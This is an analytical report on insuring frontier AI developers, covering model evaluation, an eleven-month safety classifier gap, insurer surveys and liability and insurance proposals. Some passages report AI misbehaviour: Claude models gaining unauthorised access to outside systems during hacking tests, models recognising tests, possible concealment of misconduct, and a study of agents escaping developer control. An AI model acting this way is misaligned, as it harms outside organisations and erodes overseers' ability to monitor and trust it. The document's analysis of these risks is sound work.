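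## What an underwriter can find out about a frontier model

An underwriter who wanted more detail than Anthropic's prospectus gives would have to test the company's models or ask someone who had tested them. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a vetted group of partners because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Two months later the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re published a report on what such restricted models mean for insurers.

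Ed Pocock of the broker Gallagher Re argues that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced" (*Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, Insurance Business). He says an insurer that can't see the risk may charge extra for its uncertainty, which raises the price for everyone.

Pocock's warning is a little too strong. Gallagher Re's own report notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Mythos and found it strong at offensive hacking, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). The institute also found that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model already publicly available, did about as well. An insurer of Anthropic itself could make access to the model a condition of cover. The warning applies better to the insurers of everyone else.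 Those insurers may have to pay when someone uses such a model to attack their customers, and they have no contract with Anthropic through which to demand a test.

Part of the danger for those insurers is how quickly attackers now exploit software flaws. Gallagher Re cites data that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. A company that told its insurer it installed security updates within a month would have been reassuring in 2018, but attackers could now reach that company weeks before it installs an update.

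Jim Williamson, who runs the insurer Everest, sounded less worried. He told a rating agency's conference in June that the media had exaggerated the Mythos story and that cyber insurers were in the same arms race as before AI (Insurance Journal, *Mythos Myths*, 2026). An insurer has good reason to sound calm at such an event.

### Test scores and claims

Anyone can look up how a public model scores on standard benchmarks, but Gallagher Re thinks an underwriter can learn very little from these scores. Many of the best models score close to the maximum. When Gallagher Re's report came out, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 95% on a test of advanced scientific knowledge and Claude 4.5 Sonnet about 98% on a programming test. Developers also increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.

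Even an honestly reported benchmark score measures how often a model is wrong, not how much its errors could cost an insurer. Suppose two customer-service models each answer 98% of test questions correctly. In the other 2% of cases, one admits that it doesn't know and the other invents a refund policy. Only the second is likely to cause a lawsuit. Benchmarks also don't measure whether many customers' systems would fail at the same time, which is what insurers fear most.

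Better tests exist, and they are fairly cheap. One index from the testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often a model makes things up and whether its answers reflect the limits of its knowledge. Risk & Insurance reports that running the company's broader index on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. That is a small sum compared with the premium on any substantial policy. But these tests measure ordinary performance, so an insurer couldn't use them to find out whether a thief could steal the model.

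### Confidence without information

Insurers often know little even about how their existing customers use AI. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for firms that underwrite at Lloyd's of London, asked its members about 65 ways AI might cause a claim. It received 144 responses, nearly all from underwriters. Many respondents said the questions were hard to answer because insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collect little information about it when they sell a policy.

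The underwriters were still confident. Only 18% of responses called customers' management of AI risks inadequate. For one scenario, in which a professional firm's AI gives a client bad advice, 89% of underwriters thought customers' precautions were adequate, but 33% did not know whether customers tested their AI properly. At least a fifth must therefore have approved of the precautions without knowing whether the testing was adequate.

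The percentages are weak evidence because no scenario received more than 19 responses. Every figure for the cyber scenario is a multiple of one-eighth, so perhaps eight people answered it. The survey also covered businesses that use AI, not the companies that build the most capable models. Its most reliable finding is probably that underwriters admitted how little they knew. In *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026), David Powell, the association's head of technical underwriting, says that underwriters already see early signs of how AI could contribute to claims.

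### What a developer's application would have to cover

An application from a frontier developer would need to cover at least five subjects. For each one, the insurer could check some things itself and hire an expert to check others, but would have to take the developer's word for the rest.

| Subject | What the insurer could check itself | What a hired evaluator could check | What rests on the developer's word |
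|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | How the public version behaves | What the model can do with its safeguards removed | That the evaluator received the strongest model, and that the developer reported every bad result |
| Safeguards | Whether well-known tricks get past them | Whether expert attackers get past them | That they keep running for every product and customer after the test |
| Security of the model's weights | Certificates, and systems that face the internet | Who has access, and whether a hired team can break in | That nobody has already copied the weights |
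| Internal use | Almost nothing | Samples of what AI agents did inside the company | That the samples are typical |
| Incidents | Press reports, lawsuits and public notices | The records that the developer hands over | That those records are complete |

Dangerous capabilities are the easiest of these to examine because an evaluator can give a model a hard task and see whether it succeeds. A failure is less informative, since a better prompt or more computing power might have led to success. Results are also harder to interpret when a model treats a task as a possible test. The UK AI Security Institute has described this problem, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists it among its own limitations.

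A safeguard can pass a test and then stop working. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed an eleven-month gap, which the company had not noticed earlier, in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. The company revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons because of the gap, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Eleven months is nearly the whole term of an ordinary insurance policy. A developer unaware of such a gap would tell its insurer in good faith that the classifier was running, and an evaluator who tested a different product might well agree. The insurer would do better to ask for a continuous record of what each classifier had screened, which could reveal a gap within days.

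A model's weights are a computer file, and a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. So although an evaluator can establish that a break-in would be difficult today, they can't easily rule out that one happened last year. Cyber insurers face much the same problem, and an insurer of AI developers could reuse the scans and checks they have developed.

Developers' own use of their models is much harder to see from outside. Frontier developers now give AI agents a large share of their programming and research, often using models they have not released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether such agents might escape their developers' control. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, so developers will evidently let an outsider examine some of their internal use.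 But the study covered only one month, and an insurer would be liable for the whole year.

### The incident that Anthropic missed

One question on the form asks about incidents. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three cases, all during tests of hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

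According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of such tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

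If Anthropic had filled in an insurance application on 1 August, it would have honestly but wrongly reported three incidents. In Illinois, where even an innocent misstatement can void a policy, the insurer might have had grounds to rescind if it could prove that a fourth incident would have changed its terms. A sensible policy would instead require the developer to search again when it finds a gap, and to report the results.

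Anthropic, not METR, found the fourth incident, because it was preparing evidence for someone else to read. This is a good argument for letting underwriters demand raw records instead of summaries, even if they never read most of the records. The final search should reassure an insurer only to a limited extent, because it relied on Claude. If the worry is that Claude models might conceal misconduct, such a search is weaker evidence than one by people or by another company's model.

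Testing also creates risk. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and the models ran without their usual safeguards, as OpenAI's models did before the Hugging Face break-in. An insurer that demands more of these tests should specify in the policy who pays when one goes wrong.

### What METR could and could not conclude

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest equivalent to a completed insurance application, and METR has reviewed parts of them with access to non-public material. In the August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" six months before. In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had read the internal version of the report but nothing beyond it, and they call their review relatively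 lightweight.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an underwriter who had read only that version would have overrated the monitoring.

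An insurer would find this conclusion hard to use. A judgement that rests on a model's limited ability no longer applies once the developer trains a better one, which could happen several times during the policy term. "Low" is also imprecise. Most people would call both a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance a year low, but on a $1 billion policy the first means an expected payout of $1 million a year and the second means $10,000.

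The doubt about detection matters even more for the price, because a reassuring review should lower the price very little if a dangerous developer would probably have received one too. Suppose an insurer thinks one developer in ten is dangerous, with a 2% yearly chance of using up a $1 billion policy, while the others have a 0.1% chance. Before any review, the expected payout is $2.9 million a year per developer. The table assumes that 95% of safe developers receive a reassuring review.

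| Share of dangerous developers that also get a reassuring review | Chance that a reassured insurer is covering a dangerous developer | Expected payout | Discount that the review justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.6% | $2.4 million | 16% |
| 10% | 1.2% | $1.2 million | 58% |

A developer would therefore gain much more from passing a review it could have failed. That gives a safe developer some reason to open its records, provided the insurer can tell a rigorous review from a lenient one.

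METR got much better access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The speedup matters to an insurer because faster research makes tests go out of date sooner. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

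An insurer bound to secrecy could in principle see the evidence Anthropic redacted for the public, but much of it had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If an insurance policy had required Anthropic to report crossing that threshold, Anthropic and the insurer could have argued for months about whether it had done so.

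The private and public versions of Anthropic's report also differed in tone. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

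No court would call the public sentence false, but the same wording might still matter on an insurance form. An underwriter who charged more above a factor of two would want to know that the estimate was 1.97 and uncertain. The form should require the estimate, its range and the supporting data, and let the underwriter decide whether to treat the estimate as above two.

Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's October review or veto its publication. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review of the text. An insurer should not accept such terms, because a good review is much weaker evidence if the developer could have withheld a bad one. The insurer could avoid this problem by hiring the evaluator itself and receiving the findings directly.

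### Insurers that already test AI products

A few companies examine AI systems before insuring them, though mostly systems that do a particular job for a particular business. Snape (2026) reports in *Does AI need its own insurance market?* that dedicated AI policies are gaining ground, while much of the risk still spans older kinds of business insurance. In June 2026 the insurer CFC instead added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing product lines, according to CSIS.

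Munich Re's cover for systems that fall below an agreed accuracy is the simplest case, and it resembles fuel-tank insurance much more than nuclear insurance. Suppose a mortgage-screening tool makes 10,000 decisions a month and the policy pays if more than 5% turn out to be wrong. Munich Re can estimate the error rate by running the tool on old applications whose outcomes it knows. Within a month or two of selling the policy, it will have thousands of new results to check that estimate against.

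Armilla and AIUC insure against a wider range of failures. AIUC ties its policies for AI agents to audits against its own standard, AIUC-1, much as the Hartford company tied boiler insurance to inspections. The agent's seller also gets a certificate to show to customers. AIUC already asks for more than most cyber insurers did in their first two decades.

Testing works well for common failures but badly for very rare ones. If an agent gets through 10,000 varied attacks without a serious failure, an underwriter can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At 1,000 conversations a day, that still allows for a failure every three or four days, and at a million conversations a day, it allows for 300 failures a day. These figures also assume that real users behave like the testers. Gallagher Re says that the range of possible inputs to a working AI system is practically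 infinite.

The companies in this market also have an interest in how people see it. AIUC writes the standard, sells the insurance and benefits when businesses see the certificate as necessary. It would lose customers if its audits failed too many of them. Insurance Business reports that Munich Re helped produce a survey in which 63% of executives wanted this kind of insurance. Armilla can lose at most $25 million on one customer, and AIUC at most $50 million, which weakens the usual reassurance that insurers have their own money at risk. A firm that sells cover for larger insurers on commission may bear even less of the loss itself.

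These policies would in any case be too small to matter to a frontier developer, and the tests would leave out most of the five subjects above. Someone auditing a customer-service agent has no reason to check whether a foreign government could steal the underlying model.

### Pricing what has never happened

Insurers have some records of ordinary AI losses. The insurer Testudo's cumulative count of lawsuits over generative AI in the United States grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to CSIS. That figure is less dramatic than it looks, because a cumulative count can only rise and this one started from almost nothing. CSIS also cites 362 AI incidents that the Stanford AI Index tracked in 2025, and individual losses such as the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to criminals who used fake video of its executives. These records don't help much in estimating the risk of an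 AI catastrophe, because none has occurred.

The usual method for such risks is to break the event into steps and estimate each one. The table uses invented numbers to do this for a terrorist attack that relies on a developer's model and would use up a $1 billion policy.

| Step | Estimate | Who could improve the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts to use the model for a mass attack | 2 a year | The developer, from its usage records, and intelligence agencies |
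| Chance that the safeguards fail to stop an attempt | 10% | Evaluators who attack the safeguards |
| Chance that the model's help makes the attack possible | 5% | Evaluators who test the model without safeguards |
| Chance that the attack then succeeds on a large scale | 10% | Specialists in such attacks, roughly |

Multiplying these percentages gives a chance of 0.1% a year and an expected payout of $1 million. If each of the three could be three times too high or too low, the expected payout could be from about $37,000 to $27 million. The extremes require all three guesses to be wrong in the same direction, but an insurer with its own money at risk will probably charge something nearer the top of the range than the middle. A developer with good test results could then save a lot by sharing them, because an evaluator can measure two of the three percentages.

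Trout defends this kind of pricing and cites nuclear power, pandemics, terrorism and cyberattacks as risks for which insurers had few past losses to go by. He distinguishes known unknowns, which are dangers that people have identified but whose probability is uncertain, from unknown unknowns, which are dangers that nobody has thought of. The table lists only known unknowns.

In his cases, nuclear insurers judged the chance of an accident much better than the government did, while cyber insurers knew about ransomware and still misjudged how common it would become. The cyber insurers recovered by raising premiums sharply, which they could do because the early losses were small enough to survive. An insurer that misjudges the risk of an AI catastrophe as badly may fail before it can correct its prices.

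CSIS uses three of the same four cases as evidence against private cover. It says private insurers have historically needed government support to cover nuclear accidents, terrorism and pandemics. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government reinsures catastrophic terrorism losses. Trout and CSIS can both be right, because estimating a probability is a different problem from having the money to pay. The nuclear insurers estimated the probability well but offered cover for only a small part of the cost of a bad accident.

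An insurer also has to decide how to treat dangers that nobody has thought of. It can cover only the causes listed in the policy, which leaves victims of anything else unpaid, or it can cover everything and add an allowance for surprises to the premium. A developer can't reduce that allowance much by being candid, because it doesn't know about those dangers either.

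## Proposals to make frontier developers insure against catastrophe

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems liable for harm even if nobody had been careless, and would require them to carry insurance. The Parliament's draft capped compensation for deaths and injuries at €2 million per incident, which suited small accidents such as a drone crash better than a catastrophe. The Commission left the insurance requirement out of its own proposal in 2022, promising only to reconsider it later, and withdrew the proposal in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, has supported mandatory insurance modelled on the rules for nuclear power.

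Trout's 2025 paper sets out what a mandate for frontier developers might look like, and also what a bad one would look like.

### When insurance should reduce harm

Trout thinks insurers can improve a firm's incentives only where those incentives are poor. He therefore expects insurers to have the most to correct where a firm endangers strangers rather than its own customers, especially where the danger is a catastrophe so unlikely that managers ignore it.

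Frontier developers have several reasons to neglect safety besides their limited ability to pay for a disaster. They are racing for a market that may have few winners, so they could lose customers if they spend time on safety. A developer that funds safety research bears the whole cost, while its rivals can get much of the benefit by copying the results. Developers may also expect the government to rescue them after a disaster, a problem economists call charity hazard. An insurer isn't in the race and has to hold capital against a disaster, so it has more reason to take the danger seriously.

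Moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care, may also be weaker when a loss is very unlikely. Trout cites an experiment that found this, possibly because people take few precautions against such losses even without insurance. But the experiment studied individuals, and some AI developers employ whole teams to think about catastrophe.

How much good an insurer does depends on the risk, the customer, the kind of insurer and the number of competitors. According to Trout, nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals. He thinks this is because the firms a mutual insures also own it, know each other's business and can put pressure on each other. Selection may also explain part of the pattern, since firms that already trust each other and want to be safer are more likely to form a mutual.

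He generally prefers a single insurer for the whole industry, but notes that it might discourage safety improvements where victims must prove carelessness, a danger that matters a good deal for his own proposal. In such cases, courts often compare a company's conduct with the industry's usual practice. Suppose one of five developers starts testing every new model for three months before release. If this becomes the usual practice, the other four are easier to sue until they do the same, and the single insurer would have to pay the claims against all four. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for the harm whatever the usual practice is, so it has no such reason to keep standards low.

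### A bad mandate and a better one

Trout compares two ways of writing the law.

| | The worse mandate | The better mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that use their models | The few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | All kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers must cover failures of critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and widespread failures of AI agents |
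| Captives | Allowed | Barred |
| Insurer's finances | No particular rating | A high rating, such as an A from AM Best |

Insurers would probably sell cover willingly under the worse mandate. Competition for a new market would push premiums down, and most insurers would study the risk only modestly, then wait to see what claims came in. They would exclude catastrophes if they could. The largest companies would use their own captive insurers. Businesses would at least get clearer policies, but a government could say it had made AI developers insure even though nobody had closely examined the worst dangers.

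Banning exclusions from policies would help only a little if the coverage limit stayed at $100 million. One insurance insider told Trout that insurers might then set up a working group at best, and at worst would give the job to someone already busy.

Under the better mandate, an insurer could lose billions on each of a handful of customers, so it could not safely wait to learn from the first few claims. It would have to work out in advance how a catastrophe might happen and examine each developer closely. Trout also proposes that the law require insurers, perhaps together with the government, to search regularly for threats they have not yet considered.

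### What the better mandate would cost

Based on his conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few would sell a policy of up to a few hundred million dollars for about 6–10% of the limit each year, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance.

| Policy limit | Yearly premium at 6% | Yearly premium at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $18 million | $30 million |
| $500 million | $30 million | $50 million |
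| $2 billion, if anyone would sell it at these rates | $120 million | $200 million |

Anthropic took in about $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so even the $200 million premium would cost little more than a day's revenue. Finding a seller would be harder. Trout expects the market to fail much above $500 million, because there are almost no court decisions or past losses to go by and the technology changes quickly.

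Insurers would also have very few customers to spread the risk over. An insurer that sold $2 billion of cover to each of five developers, at an annual premium of 6–10% of the cover, would collect $600 million to $1 billion a year. If one event used up all five policies, it would owe $10 billion, or between 10 and 17 years of premiums. The 6–10% is a rough figure from private conversations, and prices in a young market can change fast, but better information would not solve the problem of having so few customers.

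It is less clear how much a $2 billion policy would achieve. Anthropic has $131 billion in cash and can pay for a $2 billion accident itself. The policy would increase the money available to victims by about 1.5% and cover the first $2 billion of any loss. In Shavell's model, that coverage slightly weakens Anthropic's incentive to take care unless the insurer can observe what it does. The policy's value for a developer this rich therefore depends almost entirely on what the insurer learns and requires. For a developer with little cash, the policy would also matter because victims might have no other source of $2 billion.

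Discounts would give the insurer little influence, just as they would with the smaller policies developers can buy today. The insurer's power to refuse cover would matter far more, since under a mandate a developer without cover would have to stop.

### A mutual owned by the developers

Because few insurers are willing to sell this cover, Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they did not. Such an association is a pool through which the government makes insurers share a risk that none of them wants. He expects the pool to do somewhat less than a mutual to prevent accidents and to charge much more, because a mutual returns its surplus to its members.

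*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) makes the case for the mutual at greater length. It argues that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. With the developers' own money at stake, a mutual would enforce shared safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool money for safety research.

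The developers would have to provide most of that money. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) want the mutual to work with ordinary insurers and reinsurers, but don't expect those firms to supply most of the cover.

Suppose five developers in a mutual share its losses equally, and one of them could take a precaution that costs $30 million a year and cuts the mutual's expected annual losses by $50 million. The developer's own share of the saving is only $10 million, so it would not take the precaution voluntarily. The other four would save $40 million between them, so they have good reason to make the precaution a condition of membership. But they would first have to discover that the developer isn't taking it, and the developer has good reason not to tell them, because complying would leave it $20 million a year worse off.

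### What rivals would tell each other

Trout suggests that developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators do with their industry body. These engineers would be hard to fool, but AI developers compete far more than nuclear operators did.

Law firms may be a better precedent. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) points out that many of the largest American firms have formed mutuals to insure each other against malpractice claims, although they compete fiercely and could buy commercial insurance. But a developer that explains why its model deceived the testers may have to tell its rivals how it trained the model, whereas a law firm can admit to missing a filing deadline without revealing how it wins cases.

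Developers would probably be most open about accidents whose details have no commercial value. If a configuration mistake connected a test to the internet, other developers would want to know, but they would learn little about how to build a better model. Developers would be much more guarded about what an unreleased model can do. The mutual could overcome some of this reluctance by giving the raw records only to permanent staff bound to secrecy, who would pass on the lesson without the details. Engineers on loan would be riskier, because they eventually go back to a competitor.

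Lawsuits also give developers a reason to keep quiet, as they do for companies with cyber insurance. A developer that shares a frank review of an incident with four rivals could find it harder to keep the review out of court.

Trout argues that the mutual would be independent enough to be strict because no single member would control its board. That protects it from one reckless member, but not from several who all want cheap cover and undemanding standards. The requirement for a high financial rating would limit underpricing, but a solvent mutual could still fail to question its members closely. Members also gain little by publicizing each other's failures. Insurers don't usually publish what each customer pays, so outsiders probably wouldn't learn which developer the mutual considered most dangerous.

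Trout, Kvist and Dattani all work for AIUC, which insures AI agents and writes a safety standard for them. A mutual would need standards, audits and underwriters, and AIUC could hope to supply some of these. Trout's 2025 paper says that AIUC did not fund the research, and he did the work for his January 2026 article before joining the company. Still, the most uncertain part of the plan is how honestly rivals would deal with each other, and an assessment of this by someone who does not sell AI insurance would be useful.

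### Selling the risk to investors

Any insurance policy has a limit, and a catastrophe could easily cause more than $2 billion in damage. Reti and Weil (2026) propose in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* to raise more money from investors through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a company set up for the purpose, which keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly coupon, much like a premium. If a catastrophe that meets the bond's definition happens, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. Because the money is set aside in advance, victims would not have to worry about an insurer being unable to pay.

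Reti and Weil assume investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year, and would want another four to six times that amount for taking on such an uncertain risk. This gives a coupon of 10–14%. If five large developers paid $10 million each, the $50 million would support about $350–500 million of cover. They think the market could reach $3–5 billion within years. At the start, though, the five developers together would have less cover than Trout wants for each of them.

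The bonds would increase public disclosure more than any of the other proposals. The coupon each developer pays would depend partly on a Catastrophic Risk Index, a published safety rating that draws on independent assessments. To attract investors, developers would have to publish measures of their technical and operational risk and let outside auditors check them. Anyone could then see which developers had to pay higher coupons.

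The price would be hard to interpret because it would depend on investors' nervousness as well as the expected loss. By Reti and Weil's formula, a 12% coupon could mean an expected loss of 2.4% and fairly calm investors, who want four times that on top, or an expected loss of 1.7% and nervous investors, who want six times. A rise from 10% to 14% might not mean that the danger had grown. Reti and Weil suggest that if nobody bought the bonds, this would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they did not understand the bonds, or did not want to lose money in the same week that AI shares crashed. Comparing two developers' bonds would be more informative, since general nervousness should affect both.

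Trout and colleagues doubt that such a market would reveal the risk by itself. Investors know far less than developers, so someone would still have to do an expensive assessment before investors could set a sensible price. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, partly because investors have to put up the whole sum in advance.

The bonds also need a clear rule for when investors lose their money. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) identifies the lack of an AI-specific trigger measure as the main thing missing. Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger:

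- A court award is accurate but slow.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above some threshold, is quicker but may not match the real harm.
- Total losses across the industry avoid arguments over whose model was to blame, but they weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

They suggest combining the first two, so that the money would go into escrow after a measurable event and a court would later release it. This would help disclosure, though they do not discuss it, because a developer that wanted the money would have to show that the event had happened, whereas an ordinary defendant does better if nobody can show it.

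### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that when a developer cannot pay all the damages it owes, the rest of the industry should cover the remainder. He calls this shared residual liability, and models it on the funds through which American insurers pay the customers of a failed insurer. It resembles the charge on nuclear operators, except that each developer's share would depend on how risky it is. That share would be calculated from factors such as the developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

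Suppose a developer causes $300 billion of harm and can pay $100 billion. Four rivals, with risk scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10, would divide the remaining $200 billion. The rival with a score of 40 would owe $80 billion, or about $67 billion if it had cut its score to 30. At a 0.1% yearly chance of such a disaster, the lower score would save it an average of about $13 million a year. But under this formula, it could lower its score only by using less computing power or earning less money. Its score would not change if it ran better safety tests or lied about them.

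In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman hopes mainly that developers would watch each other. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, share tools for controlling their models, or form a mutual insurer. He would add an explicit antitrust exemption to remove any doubt that such agreements were legal. He leaves the methods to the developers, who know more than a regulator and can act faster.

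This gives rivals a strong reason to question each other, but it doesn't automatically entitle them to answers. If a developer refused an audit, the others would still cover its disasters. Unless the developers chose to buy insurance, there would also be no premium for the public to see before a disaster.

Shared liability would also change rivals' interests in court. At present, when victims sue one developer, the others have little money at stake. Under Friedman's plan they could owe tens of billions if the victims won, so they would all have reason to help the defendant hide damaging evidence. The plan might well improve monitoring before an accident but make developers less honest after one.

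Developers might take more risks if their rivals paid part of the bill. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the developer that caused the harm spend everything it has before the others pay. But he worries that bankruptcy might destroy a company close to an important safety discovery, or hand its staff and technology to somebody less careful. One alternative is for that developer to pay up to a fixed sum, after which the others start to pay and it repays them over time.

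He adds that some moral hazard could be useful, since developers who fear that a rival has become reckless have more reason to restrain it. That works only if they can restrain it. They would also need to be able to pay, but a catastrophe large enough to ruin one frontier developer would probably cut the value of the others just when payment was due.

### Federal reinsurance

The government is likely to pay part of the cost of a very large disaster, whatever the law says. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes a three-tier system to arrange this funding in advance. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the extreme losses. His precedents include insurance schemes for nuclear power, terrorism, crops, floods and medical malpractice.

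Unlike Trout's mutual, which would concentrate on catastrophes, the pool would cover small and frequent accidents. By Trout's reasoning, insurers have less to correct in such accidents, so the pool might stabilize the market without making developers much safer. The federal tier has more potential, because the government could require safety measures and disclosure from any developer that wanted its protection. Stetler argues that such a system would detect new dangers earlier and produce information for governing AI.

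Suppose there is a 0.1% yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, and private insurance pays the first $10 billion while the government pays the rest. The government's expected cost is $90 million a year. If it charges nothing, developers and their insurers receive that amount as a subsidy. If it charges a fee based on each developer's safety, it needs people who can judge that safety, and it could publish their assessments.

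The precedents have had mixed results. Trout and colleagues write that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net revenue, while the terrorism programme is a straight subsidy that may have made its beneficiaries less careful. They also suggest that, in return for what it demands, the government could offer summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps with hacking or with weapons of mass destruction. Only a government could offer these scores, which would be very useful to an underwriter and would not be written by the developer.

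Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes a much cheaper step. The federal government has for years required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to require the same for the worst AI risks. This would produce estimates before anyone had agreed on a mandate. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares six arrangements and finds that the full federal guarantee has the greatest capacity for extreme losses but the poorest near-term political prospects, since no disaster has yet forced Congress to act.

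| Proposal | Who pays for a catastrophe | Who asks the questions | What the public might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced pool | Insurers | The pool's underwriters | Probably no premium for any one developer |
| Mutual | Mostly the developers | The mutual's staff and rivals' engineers | Probably no premium for any one developer |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Auditors and the makers of the index | Each developer's coupon, safety rating and bond price |
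| Shared residual liability | The other developers, once the one at fault runs out of money | Rivals, if they can agree on access | No price before a disaster |
| Three tiers | Insurers, then the government | Insurers, and the government if it sets conditions | A federal fee, if there is one |

These arrangements can also be combined. For example, a mutual could buy some of its reinsurance from bond investors, which would make at least one price public.

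### Washington turns to liability

All of these proposals depend on developers owing damages. In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration presented liability as an alternative to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better. President Trump added that the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand.

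On 9 October, just after Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told developers that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. The statement threatened consequences but did not specify them. An insurer would welcome prompt reports, but a developer deciding whether to make one would want to know the consequences of not reporting.

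Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough. Few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be, or how to divide the blame between the developer and a customer who gave the model its instructions. An insurer can't price a policy well if nobody knows when the developer would owe money.

Senators were debating a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft bill would also let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier for victims to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a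 framework for catastrophic risks on the same day (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks, goes furthest on liability. According to the institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the bill would make frontier developers strictly liable if their model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does $1 billion of property damage. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer that publishes a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to them.

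This is close to the liability rule that Trout wants, since victims would not have to prove carelessness and could claim only from frontier developers. But the summary lists no duty to insure, and the Future of Life Institute describes the harm as larger than any insurer could absorb. The property threshold alone is more than three times the cover that OpenAI reportedly has, so even at that threshold victims would depend on the developer's own money.

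The published accounts of the Senate draft and the two Democratic plans don't mention compulsory insurance either. The debate in Washington has focused on when developers should owe money and what they should have to prove, and much less on whether they could pay.

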